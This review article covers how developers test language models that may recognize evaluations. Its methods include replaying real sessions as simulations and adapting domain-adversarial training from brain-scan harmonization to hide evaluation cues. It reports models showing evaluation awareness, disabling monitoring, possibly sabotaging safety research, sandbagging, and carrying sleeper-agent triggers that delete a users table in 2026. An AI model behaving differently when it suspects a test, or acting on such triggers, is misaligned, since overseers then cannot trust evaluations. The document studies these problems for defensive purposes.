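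To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the opening of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. With the basic simulator, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

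This is a site-prediction test that reports the judge's error rate instead of its accuracy. If the judge picks the simulation 11.6% of the time, it identifies the real ending 88.4% of the time, which is comparable to an AUC of 0.884. This test is stricter, though, because both endings in a pair share the same opening, so the judge can't succeed by noticing that they concern different tasks. With the improved simulator, the judge's accuracy fell to 50.5%.

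The researchers had alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds, but a different judge might still find clues that this one missed. The simulations were also realistic partly because the simulator could see what had really happened. That helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, which may be when new misbehaviour appears.

The most recent large test shows that a simulation realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for the next. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring, and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model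 showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in its reasoning doesn't explain the difference. Awareness that Astra never wrote down could still have contributed.

In the paired test, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this more informative than the 0.76% figure, because several different models had produced the original sessions. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the paired test does not show how easily Astra could detect the simulation.

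### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

A model may recognize a test because the surroundings are unrealistic, or because people rarely set the task outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separated these two causes, calling them environment-driven and task-driven awareness (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

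They collected real sessions of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a language model to summarize the tasks. They then reran those tasks in their own test system, where another model plays the user and supplies the tools' responses. Finally, they used the same system for tasks that offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research. They showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from a real session and one from the test system, and asked which was the test.

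| | Real surroundings | Test surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | Staff sessions | Hard to tell from staff sessions |
| Tasks that invite sabotage | No data | Recognized as tests |

On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did slightly worse than chance, so the surroundings were fairly convincing. (A score well below 50% would also show that a model could detect a difference, but had the labels reversed.) The models could still tell the sabotage tasks from real sessions, and they often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject matter in their explanations.

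Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness doesn't necessarily invalidate a test. If a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in use. The argument requires that such tasks occur in real use, but the table cell that would hold the evidence is empty. The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but it can't rule out a model that sabotages research only when confident that nobody will catch it.

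Deployment simulation avoids this problem for tasks that people already give to models, because the old conversations supply both the task and its context. It can't fill the empty cell, because a conversation has to happen before anyone can replay it.

### A public set of conversations

Only developers have access to their users' conversations, so outsiders can't run this kind of simulation in the same way. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. The replay system stayed the same while the sample changed, so the loss of accuracy mainly measures what Yamashita and colleagues would call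 sampling bias.

Replaying WildChat conversations was moderately less accurate than replaying recent private ones. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in a given category 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking in the old conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original chats had never done it. So a replay can reveal a new kind of misbehaviour if an old request gives the model an opportunity for it.

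WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations were short, with no more than two messages from the user. Williams and colleagues added half a case to each count before comparing rates, and found an average error of only 2.5 times across all types of misaligned behaviour. A few very small counts may therefore explain much of the 37-fold difference.

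A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes test scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest more cautiously that common faults such as overconfidence determine both rankings. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, though switching to another OpenAI judge hardly changed the order.

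### Rare failures and new abilities

A replay can find only what happens in the conversations it includes. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. An unknown kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be discovered. With about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds that would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming their search notices anything that occurs at least ten times.

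Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one failure, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million. A widely used product could reach 10 million conversations soon after release.

One remedy is to replay risky conversations more often than they occur and then adjust the failure rate to account for the oversampling. If one conversation in 1,000 is risky, and the model fails in one risky conversation in 10,000, the overall rate is one in 10 million. A developer who replayed 100,000 risky conversations would expect ten failures, whereas replaying conversations at random would take about 10 million replays per failure. Dividing the rate of 10 in 100,000 by 1,000 gives the overall rate. This works only if the developer can identify the risky conversations and knows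 how common they are. Failures outside that group would go uncounted. OpenAI has built a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating.

Another approach changes the model instead of the sample. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant of it that had received less safety training and showed the harmful behaviours more often. They interpolated between the two to estimate how often the safer one fails, using a thirtieth of the runs that ordinary sampling would need.

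Neither remedy helps with behaviour that depends on something new. If a model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, the old conversations give it no opportunity to misuse that tool. People also ask for different things once a model becomes more capable. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across the GPT-5 series do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Yamashita and colleagues' method had a similar limit, since scans of healthy men can't show how a scanner affects a patient's images. Imaging researchers could at least recruit patients to travel. A developer who wants to study a new ability before release has to write new tasks for it, and the model may recognize them as tests, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all of the purpose-built evaluations in Williams and colleagues' study.

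## Domain-adversarial training to remove scanner information from brain images

ComBat and the travelling-subject correction both adjust finished measurements, such as the thickness of a brain region. A neural network that takes a whole scan as input computes its own measurements, called features, and some of them may reflect the scanner. Domain-adversarial training discourages such features while the network is learning. It penalizes the network whenever a second network can predict from the features which site a scan came from.

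### Scanner traces after careful preprocessing

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested how much site information survives standard preprocessing under favourable conditions. They matched 296 people from a Cambridge study of ageing with 296 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, by age and sex. Both studies had used Siemens scanners of the same field strength with similar settings. They removed the skull from each image, evened out the brightness, aligned the brains and standardized the intensities. A classifier still identified the right study for 97% of scans, and for 99% when the alignment also scaled each brain to a standard size.

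They then trained classifiers to tell men from women. With both sexes balanced across the two studies, accuracy was 83%. It fell to 80% when the images were scaled to remove differences in brain size, which help predict sex. When all the women came from Cambridge and all the men from UK Biobank, accuracy on the scaled images rose to 99%, because the classifier could succeed by recognizing the scanner. A classifier trained only on scaled UK Biobank images was right for 62% of the Cambridge scans, compared with 78% for one trained and tested in Cambridge.

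Site information is also present in very coarse images. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank scans from six sites to 12 × 12 × 12 points and still predicted the site with a score of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks with random weights preserved this information about as well as trained ones. A network will therefore usually preserve site information unless its training discourages it.

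### Reversing a gradient

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed the method for cases where researchers have labelled examples from one environment and only unlabelled examples from another. The network has three parts:

- The **feature extractor** turns a scan into features.
- The **task head** uses the features to predict the quantity of interest, such as the person's age.
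- The **environment classifier** uses the same features to predict the site.

Each prediction has a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The objective combines the two losses:

E = task loss − λ × environment loss

Training adjusts the weights of the extractor and the task head to make E small. It adjusts the weights of the environment classifier to make E large, which means making the classifier's own loss small. λ sets how much removing site information counts relative to the task.

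One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of scans from both sites and compute their features.
2. Calculate the task loss on the scans with known ages and the environment loss on all of them.
3. Update the task head to reduce the task loss, and the environment classifier to reduce the environment loss.
4. Update the extractor's weights θ, using a step size μ: θ ← θ − μ × (task gradient − λ × environment gradient).

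A gradient gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The minus sign before λ makes the extractor raise the environment loss instead. Ganin and colleagues implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the environment classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient sent back to the extractor, so the rest of the training can run on standard software.

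Suppose a scan from site B has a single feature with the value 2, and the classifier's probability for site B is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88. The environment gradient for this feature is −0.12, because a higher value would raise that probability. Suppose the task gradient is −0.05, so a higher value would also reduce the task loss. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.05 + 0.12 = +0.07, and the update lowers the feature, which makes the site harder to identify. With λ = 0.2, the combined gradient is −0.05 + 0.024 = −0.026, and the update raises the feature because the task gradient is now the larger of the two terms. Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the environment classifier's signal is noisy early in training.

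The method follows from a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. The theorem states that, apart from sampling error, a model's error in a new environment is at most the sum of three quantities: its error in the old environment, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two environments apart, and the lowest combined error that any single predictor could achieve in both. Adversarial training is designed to reduce the first two, but it can increase the third.

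The benefits of adversarial training varied by task. When Ganin and colleagues trained networks to judge reviews of one kind of product and tested them on another, adversarial training beat ordinary training in 9 of 12 cases, but its average advantage was only 0.2 percentage points. For networks trained on synthetic digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, it closed almost 80% of the gap between ordinary training and training on labelled photographs.

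### The confusion loss

Gradient reversal trains the extractor to make the environment classifier wrong, although the aim is to make it uncertain. In *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021) had this problem when they tried gradient reversal on scans from two datasets. After training, the classifier was right only 7.2% of the time, so reversing its answers would still identify the scanner.

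They therefore used a confusion loss, which is lowest when the classifier gives every site the same probability. For N sites with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N,

confusion loss = −(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N.

The table compares the two losses for a scan from one of two sites. Gradient reversal trains the extractor to increase the environment loss, while the alternative trains it to reduce the confusion loss.

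| Probability given to the true site | Environment loss | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.20 |

Gradient reversal favours the last row, where the classifier is confidently wrong. The confusion loss favours the middle row.

Dinsdale and colleagues first trained the extractor, task head and environment classifier without any penalty, until the task error stopped improving. This ensured that the classifier could identify scanners before they began removing scanner information. They then made three updates for each batch. The first trained the extractor and task head on the task. The second trained the environment classifier with the extractor fixed, and the third changed only the extractor, to reduce the confusion loss. They call the second and third updates "unlearning".

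### Predicting age from three datasets

The main test was to predict people's ages from their scans. The training data included 5,508 scans from UK Biobank, 813 from the American OASIS study and 452 from Whitehall II, a study of British civil servants. Each study used a different Siemens scanner, and the OASIS scanner had half the field strength of the other two. Because UK Biobank was much larger, Dinsdale and colleagues also gave each dataset equal weight in the task loss. They trained another network with equal weights but no unlearning, to separate the two effects. The table shows the average error in years on people not in the training data.

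| Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall | Scanner accuracy (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Equal weights | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Equal weights and unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Unlearning reduced scanner-classification accuracy almost to chance without harming the age predictions. But most of the improvement on OASIS and Whitehall came from the equal weights, and unlearning added little.

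Unlearning helped most on a dataset left out of training. Networks trained only on OASIS and Whitehall had an average error on UK Biobank of 5.71 years with ordinary training, 4.56 with equal weights, and 3.38 with both equal weights and unlearning. Surprisingly, the last figure matches the error of the network that had also trained on UK Biobank. The benefit was less consistent for the other datasets. Compared with equal weights alone, adding unlearning reduced the error from 4.19 to 4.07 years when OASIS was left out, but raised it from 4.56 to 4.60 when Whitehall was left out.

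The method also worked with many small sites. The test used 16 sites from ABIDE, a collection of scans for autism research, with as few as 27 training scans per site. Accuracy at identifying the scanner fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, where chance is 6.25%. Age predictions improved at every site except one, whose participants were much older than those elsewhere.

In a second task, the network labelled each point in a scan as grey matter, white matter or fluid. Dinsdale and colleagues used the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well these labels overlapped with reference labels from an automatic tool. Unlearning barely changed the scores, from 0.906 to 0.910 on UK Biobank and from 0.915 to 0.916 on OASIS, while the accuracy of identifying the scanner fell from 100% to 51%.

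The 51% result came from attaching the environment classifier to the network's last layer. The network compresses each image to a narrow middle layer and then expands it again, with extra connections that bypass the middle. With the environment classifier attached only to the middle layer, a separate classifier at the last layer still identified the scanner every time.

### When age and scanner vary together

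When one site scans older people than another, removing everything that identifies the scanner also removes information about age. Dinsdale and colleagues created this problem by selecting people from UK Biobank and OASIS so that the two age ranges overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years. They then applied unlearning either to everyone or only to people in the overlapping range, and used everyone for the task loss in both cases. The networks had these average errors, in years, on test sets covering all ages:

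| Overlap and test data | Ordinary training | Unlearning on everyone | Unlearning on the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, UK Biobank | 16.5 | 6.11 | 5.49 |
| 5 years, OASIS | 15.5 | 4.44 | 4.37 |
| 10 years, UK Biobank | 9.66 | 4.20 | 3.93 |
| 10 years, OASIS | 13.6 | 4.29 | 4.04 |
| 15 years, UK Biobank | 8.91 | 3.82 | 3.75 |
| 15 years, OASIS | 10.4 | 4.39 | 3.99 |

Even unlearning on everyone was far better than ordinary training, which could use the scanner as a clue to age. Restricting unlearning to the overlapping age range helped a little more and brought scanner classification accuracy closer to chance, from 56–58% to 50–53%. In that range, age is a much weaker predictor of which scanner a person used, so the classifier has to rely more on traces of the scanner itself. Bridgeford and colleagues rely on overlap for the same reason when they match people before applying ComBat.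 Dinsdale and colleagues expect unlearning to remove information about age when there is no overlap, unless researchers can find extra scans from the same machines.

Training failed more severely when they tried to remove information about sex as well. 80% of the younger people were female and 80% of the older people were male. When they ran unlearning on everyone, training broke down after about five passes through the data. When they ran it on a subset that balanced the sexes across ages, a classifier's accuracy at predicting sex fell from 95% to 54%, and the age errors stayed close to those from ordinary training.

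### Comparisons with ComBat

Few studies compare adversarial training with ComBat directly. Dinsdale and colleagues did not, because ComBat corrects measurements while their method changes how a network computes its features. *RiTex*, which tests a new statistical correction against ComBat, excludes adversarial networks for a similar reason.

The closest recent comparison is probably Rahbar's, which used a related method called iterative null-space projection. This method trains a linear classifier to predict the site, removes the feature directions the classifier relies on, and repeats. Unlike adversarial training, it leaves the network's weights unchanged. On features from a network trained on brain scans, projection lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07, and ComBat lowered it to zero. Rahbar used the corrected features to predict sex at sites left out of training. Accuracy was 62.6%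 with projection, 61.6% with ComBat and 58.0% with no correction, but these differences were too small to be reliable. ComBat did better for autism, whose frequency varied by site, because it protected diagnosis as a covariate.

Projecting out the site directions at all five stages of a network that labels brain structures cut its Dice score from 0.84 to 0.18, while removing as many random directions left it at 0.83. The site directions evidently carried information about anatomy too. However, the part of the network that produced the labels had been trained on the original features, so retraining it might have recovered some of the loss. Dinsdale and colleagues' network learned to label tissue while it was losing site information, which may be why its scores did not fall.

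Other recent studies compare ComBat with deep-learning methods that redraw the images, and they disagree. *Evaluation of neuroCombat and deep learning harmonization for multi-site magnetic resonance neuroimaging* (2026) found that a version of ComBat for brain imaging removed every significant site effect on regional volumes, while the deep-learning method HACA3 left effects in the same regions as before. In *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques* (2025), HACA3 did best on most measures and ComBat gave more variable results. The choice of test may explain part of this disagreement, because the 2026 study compared average volumes between sites, which ComBat is designed to equalize.

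### Checking with a new classifier

Near-chance accuracy at identifying the scanner shows only that one particular classifier failed. The extractor was trained to make that classifier fail, and another might still identify the scanner.

Suppose two sites contribute 100 scans each, and the network has reduced each scan to a single feature. At site A, half the scans have the value 1 and half have 3. At site B, half have 2 and half have 4. The classifier used in training predicts site B for any value above 2.5. It is right for half the scans from each site, so its accuracy is 50%. A new classifier of the same type could use a threshold of 1.5 and be right for 75% of scans. A classifier with several thresholds could be right for all of them.

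For their age-prediction results, Dinsdale and colleagues froze the features and continued training the existing environment classifier until it stopped improving. This is a better test than using the classifier unchanged, but the classifier may still miss the remaining signal because it starts from weights that already performed poorly. Training several new classifiers from random starting weights, including more flexible ones, would be a stronger test.

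Ganin and colleagues did train new classifiers on frozen features. They used half the examples for training and the other half to measure the lowest error ε, then calculated a distance between the environments:

distance = 2 × (1 − 2ε).

This distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. It was smaller for features from adversarial training than for the raw data or the features of an ordinary network. But the classifiers were linear, so the test could have missed a pattern like the alternating values in the example.

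The same problem affects methods that alter images. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) examines the common practice of training a site classifier on raw images and applying it unchanged to harmonized ones. Such a classifier may fail only because harmonized images differ from those it was trained on. The audit therefore also trains classifiers on each method's harmonized images. If these classifiers identify the site of new harmonized images much more accurately than those trained on raw images, the harmonized images still contain site information.

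### The accuracy cost of removing site information

Even if no classifier can identify the site from the features, they may have lost information the task needs. Suppose 20% of people at hospital A have a disease, compared with 60% at hospital B. If the features carry no information about the hospital, they have the same distribution at both, so the task head must diagnose the same share of people at each. Its error rates at the two hospitals must then add up to at least 40 percentage points. For example, if it diagnoses 20% of people, it can be right about everyone at A but must miss the disease in at least 40% of all people at B.

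Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this result:

error at A + error at B ≥ ½ × (distance between outcome rates − distance between features)².

Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the outcome rates are at least as far apart as the features. In the example, the distance is about 0.35 between outcome rates and zero between features, so the bound is about 0.06. This bound is much weaker than the 0.40 from counting diagnoses, but it also covers features that retain some site information.

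Equal outcome rates do not guarantee success either. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one environment has values spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the upper half are positive cases. The other has values spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the lower half are positive. A rule that calls everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive is always right. But if a network shifts both sets of values to run from 0 to 1, the environments become indistinguishable, and a value that is positive in one is negative in the other. Any rule that is right in one environment is then wrong in the other. Task labels from both environments would reveal this error, and Dinsdale and colleagues had them in their main experiments. A developer with labels from only one environment would not notice it.

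Zhao and colleagues also trained adversarial networks to read digits from one collection and tested them on another with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly in the first few rounds and then slowly declined, even as accuracy on the original collection kept improving. The theory would predict this decline if further training removed useful information, though other kinds of overtraining could look similar.

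One remedy, proposed in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), is to align the features separately for each outcome. In the hospital example, patients should then have similar features at A and B, as should healthy people, but the hospitals can still have different shares of patients. This requires knowing or estimating who is ill at both hospitals. Researchers should still expect a site classifier to beat chance, because B has a larger share of patients. With equal numbers of people from each hospital, a classifier that guessed B for every patient and A for everyone else would be right 70% of the time, even if the features contained no information about the scanner.

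## Domain-adversarial training to remove evaluation cues from language models

Dinsdale and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from features that did not reveal the scanner. In principle, the same kind of training could stop a language model from using signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tried this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*. The paper calls the method "regime-blind fine-tuning", where a "regime" is an environment.

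### Three failures, each tied to a cue

Each experiment compares two environments that differ in a single cue, and looks for a failure that appears in only one of them.

- **Sycophancy.** The prompt describes the user as a scientist or a flat-Earther and asks about the shape of the Earth. The failure is agreeing with the flat-Earther.
- **Date-triggered code.** The prompt gives the year as 2025 or 2026 and asks for a database query. The failure is adding a command that deletes the table of users when the year is 2026. This imitates a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears.
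- **Data leakage.** The prompt may start with a debug flag. The failure is revealing a secret string when the flag is present.

Training uses Ganin and colleagues' gradient reversal with the same objective, task loss − α × environment loss, where α sets how strongly training pushes the model to hide the cue.

The environment classifier is replaced by a probe, a two-layer network that takes as input the last token's activation in the model's last layer, just before the model chooses its next token. Training changes only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and leaves the model's original weights fixed.

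In the first two tasks, the training answers depend on the cue. The model is trained to give the scientist a true answer and the flat-Earther a false one, so it can't fit these answers and also ignore who is asking. Dinsdale and colleagues wanted their network to do well on its task at every site, whereas Santos-Grueiro wants the penalty to override part of the task.

The protocol has two phases:

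1. **Rising pressure.** α rises steadily from zero to a maximum over 80 training steps. At intervals, Santos-Grueiro records the probe's accuracy, whether the failure still occurs, and whether the model still does the task properly on a companion prompt.
2. **Fixed pressure.** Santos-Grueiro chooses values of α from the range where the failure stopped. For each value, training starts again from the original model and keeps α constant. A baseline model trains on the same data with no penalty.

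The second phase is necessary because α and the amount of training rise together in the first phase. A failure that stops when α reaches 0.5 might also have stopped at 0.2 with more training steps.

### A limit on the behaviour gap

The paper justifies the method with a limit on how differently a model can behave in two environments. It gives each action a loss between 0 and B, where a higher loss means more harm, and defines the gap as the difference between the average losses in evaluation and deployment. The theorem states that

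gap ≤ B × √(2 × I),

where I is the mutual information between the interaction and the environment. The interaction is everything the model sees, and I measures how much it reveals about whether the model is in evaluation or deployment. If the two are equally likely, I runs from 0, when the interaction reveals nothing, to about 0.69 nats (the natural unit of information), when it settles the question.

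The proof starts from the fact that the environment can affect the model's actions only through what the model sees, so the actions can't contain more information about the environment than the interaction does. If the actions contain little information about the environment, the model must act in much the same way in both environments, and its average loss must also be similar.

With B = 1 and I = 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.04, or 0.2. An observer who can identify the environment 60% of the time has about 0.02 nats of information, assuming that every interaction gives equally strong evidence. The earlier scheming example had the same 60% accuracy and a gap of 0.2.

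When an observer can identify the environment 99% of the time, I is at least 0.64 nats and the limit is at least 1.13. Losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so the theorem adds no constraint here, or at any accuracy above about 95%.

A more direct limit is B × (2 × accuracy − 1), where accuracy is that of the best possible classifier. With B = 1, the limit is 0.2 at 60% accuracy and 0.98 at 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUC of 0.95 on agentic transcripts corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 88% if its scores follow normal curves of equal width. The limit would then be at least 0.76, which would allow almost any gap a developer might worry about.

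#### One loss for both environments

The last step of the proof works only if an action has the same loss in both environments. Santos-Grueiro's definition lets the loss depend on the environment, but the proof applies the evaluation loss to both.

Suppose a model always deletes the database it is working on. The loss is 0 in a test, where the database is a disposable copy, and 1 in deployment, where it is real. If the two situations look identical to the model, I is zero and the theorem implies a gap of zero, but the actual gap is 1. The theorem holds if the loss depends only on the action. Vishwarupe and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the same scoring rule in both contexts.

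#### Information in the prompt and in the model

The theorem also concerns information in the interaction, which training the model does not change. A prompt that states the year reveals the environment completely, so the limit is 1.18 both before and after training. To get a useful limit for a trained model, Santos-Grueiro would have to measure information in the model's activations instead and show that the cue can influence the answer only through those activations.

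The activation the probe reads does not meet this condition for longer answers. In the last layer, the activation of a prompt's final token determines only the first token of the answer. When the model chooses later tokens, it can still use information from the prompt through its earlier layers. In the coding task, the harmless and harmful answers begin with the same query, and the harmful one then adds the command to delete the table. A model could therefore start the answer without using the year, then use it a few tokens later. If the probe reads the prompt's final token, this could help explain why the date trigger was the hardest to remove.

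### Six results from two models

The table gives the outcome for each task and model. The last column shows whether the probe's accuracy fell to chance (50%). According to the paper, task performance did not drop in any case.

| Task | Model | Did the failure stop? | Probe at chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen | Yes, under high pressure | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Llama | Yes, in a middle range of pressure | No |
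| Date-triggered code | Qwen | No, at any pressure tried | No |
| Date-triggered code | Llama | Yes, under medium to high pressure | No |
| Data leakage | Qwen | Yes, under high pressure | Yes |
| Data leakage | Llama | Yes, in a middle range of pressure | No |

The failure stopped in five cases, but the probe fell to chance in only two of them, both with Qwen. In Llama, all three failures stopped while the probe could still identify the cue, so hiding the cue from the probe can't explain why the penalty changed Llama's behaviour.

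Some failures stopped and then returned as the penalty increased further, so a developer can't assume that a stronger penalty is safer. This fits the paper's description of Llama's sycophancy and data leakage as stopping within a "window". Santos-Grueiro also ran exploratory tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly when it suspects a test, and found no clean fall in the behaviour. Sandbagging is closer to the problem AI evaluators face than any of the three main tasks are.

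#### Disagreements within the paper

The tables and figure captions are inconsistent about Qwen's sycophancy. The table of second-phase settings lists α = 0.06 as the middle of the range where the sycophancy stopped. But according to the figure caption, the probe fell to chance at about 0.5 and the sycophancy stopped only at about 1.0. In an earlier version of the paper, both were reported at about 0.06, where the probe's accuracy was 47.5%, so the table may contain an old value.

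The earlier version tested only Qwen and reported that a pressure of 0.75 stopped the date-triggered code. The later results show no effect on that task in Qwen at any pressure. Either the result depends on small changes to the procedure or one of the reports is wrong.

The second phase should help settle such questions, but its table lists the chosen pressures without the outcomes. For Qwen's data leakage, the earlier version does report that the baseline model leaked the secret 100% of the time and the model trained at fixed pressure never did. The adapter settings also changed between phases. Under the usual LoRA convention, these settings multiplied the adapters' output by 2 in the first phase and by 0.5 in the second, so the same α may not have the same effect in both.

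#### Why a strong cue may be hard to remove

Gradient reversal gives a weak signal when the probe assigns the correct answer a probability close to 1. If the probe gives the correct year a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the environment loss with respect to the probe's output is only 0.001, and multiplying by an α of 0.75 reduces it further. The confusion loss that Dinsdale and colleagues used would give a gradient of 0.499, about 500 times as large. Santos-Grueiro did not test this explanation, but an explicit year in the prompt is the kind of cue a probe would quickly learn to identify.

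Easley and Farquhar (2025) addressed a related problem in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. They wanted models to respond to harmful instructions, or to prompts with a hidden trigger, as if they had received harmless ones. In one version of their method, they trained a classifier to detect harmful instructions until it stopped improving, froze it, and trained the model against it. They then trained the classifier again before the next round.

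For hidden triggers, one method divides the model's layers between an attacker and a defender. It first trains the middle layers, the defender, to treat a prompt with a trigger like the same prompt without one. It then trains the early layers, the attacker, to find a new internal pattern that brings the bad behaviour back, and repeats both steps.

Easley and Farquhar used domain-adversarial training to remove a backdoor that made models write insecure code. They planted a simple trigger of their own for similar behaviour and trained the models to ignore it, so they did not need to know the original trigger. The repaired models' code was as secure as that of models without the backdoor.

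Santos-Grueiro suggests that regime-blind fine-tuning could also work against unknown triggers, provided they work by signalling to the model that it is in deployment. The experiments do not test this, because in each the probe learned to detect the same cue that triggered the failure. A stronger test would be to train the model to hide one cue and then measure whether a different cue still changed its behaviour.

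Easley and Farquhar's method still requires examples of the behaviour to remove. A developer who wants to prevent misbehaviour that occurs only in deployment may not know what it looks like.

### Scores from single prompts

Each failure score comes from one fixed prompt. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so repeating the prompt gives the same answer, and the score can only be 0% or 100%.

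Santos-Grueiro sees the sudden fall in sycophancy as evidence of a structural change inside the model, and compares it to a phase transition. But a gradual change could produce the same result. If the model cannot distinguish the two users, it fits the training data best by giving the true and false answers equal probability. If the true answer's probability rises from 49% to 51%, the model's most likely answer changes and the sycophancy score falls from 100% to 0%. Reporting the probabilities over many questions would show whether they jumped.

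The task scores are also weak measures. A model that gave everyone the scientist's answer would score perfectly on the sycophancy task, and one that always returned the same harmless query would score perfectly on the coding task. Neither score shows that the model kept its general abilities.

The rules for detecting failures are also crude. In the coding task, the program counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "DROP" or "TABLE". It would miss a query that inserts a user's text unsafely, which is a common security flaw, and it would flag a harmless command to create a table. Easley and Farquhar describe an existing defence that seemed, on automatic checks, to remove a backdoor that made a model say it hated the user. When they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed hatred in other words.

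In the leakage task, the program counts any answer without the secret as useful, even a string of nonsense. The leakage and usefulness scores therefore always add up to 100%. If leakage falls from 100% to zero, usefulness must rise from zero to 100%, which contradicts the paper's report that usefulness was "preserved".

The comparison with the baseline is the best evidence that the penalty had an effect. The baseline was trained on the same data for the same number of steps, and it kept the failure in every case. The comparison matters most for data leakage, where the training answers were harmless with or without the debug flag and might have stopped the leak without the penalty.

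The experiments therefore suggest that an adversarial penalty can change a response tied to an obvious cue, but none of the cues was a real difference between evaluation and deployment. A developer would have to train on actual test prompts and real conversations, which differ in topic, format and length. The probe would probably learn the format first, as Devbunova's standard probe did. No outside team appears to have published a replication or a reply.

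#### The same behaviour in both environments

Removing information about the environment from a model's activations would make its behaviour more similar in evaluation and deployment, but the shared behaviour could be good or bad. In the sycophancy task, both users ended up with the true answer, possibly because the original model already favoured it. If a model had a strong tendency to sabotage its work and held back only during tests, successful training might cause it to sabotage its work during tests as well.

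That result would still help a developer, because the tests would reveal the problem before release. Regime-blind training might therefore be more valuable for making tests informative than for making models safe. A developer could train a copy of the model with the penalty and test the copy, although the training might also change the behaviour they wanted to measure.

### The proposed invariance certificate

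Santos-Grueiro proposes that developers publish an "invariance certificate" alongside their safety tests. It would report how well a given kind of probe can identify the environment from a given layer of the model. Auditors would treat it as one piece of evidence, and the decision to release a model would not depend on it alone.

The case for looking inside models rests partly on a companion paper, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, in which Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that passing a finite set of tests can't show that a model is aligned. A model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same results. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour was less consistent when the prompt only implied one. The argument resembles Vishwarupe and colleagues' proof that a pooled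 average can't reveal the evaluation-deployment gap.

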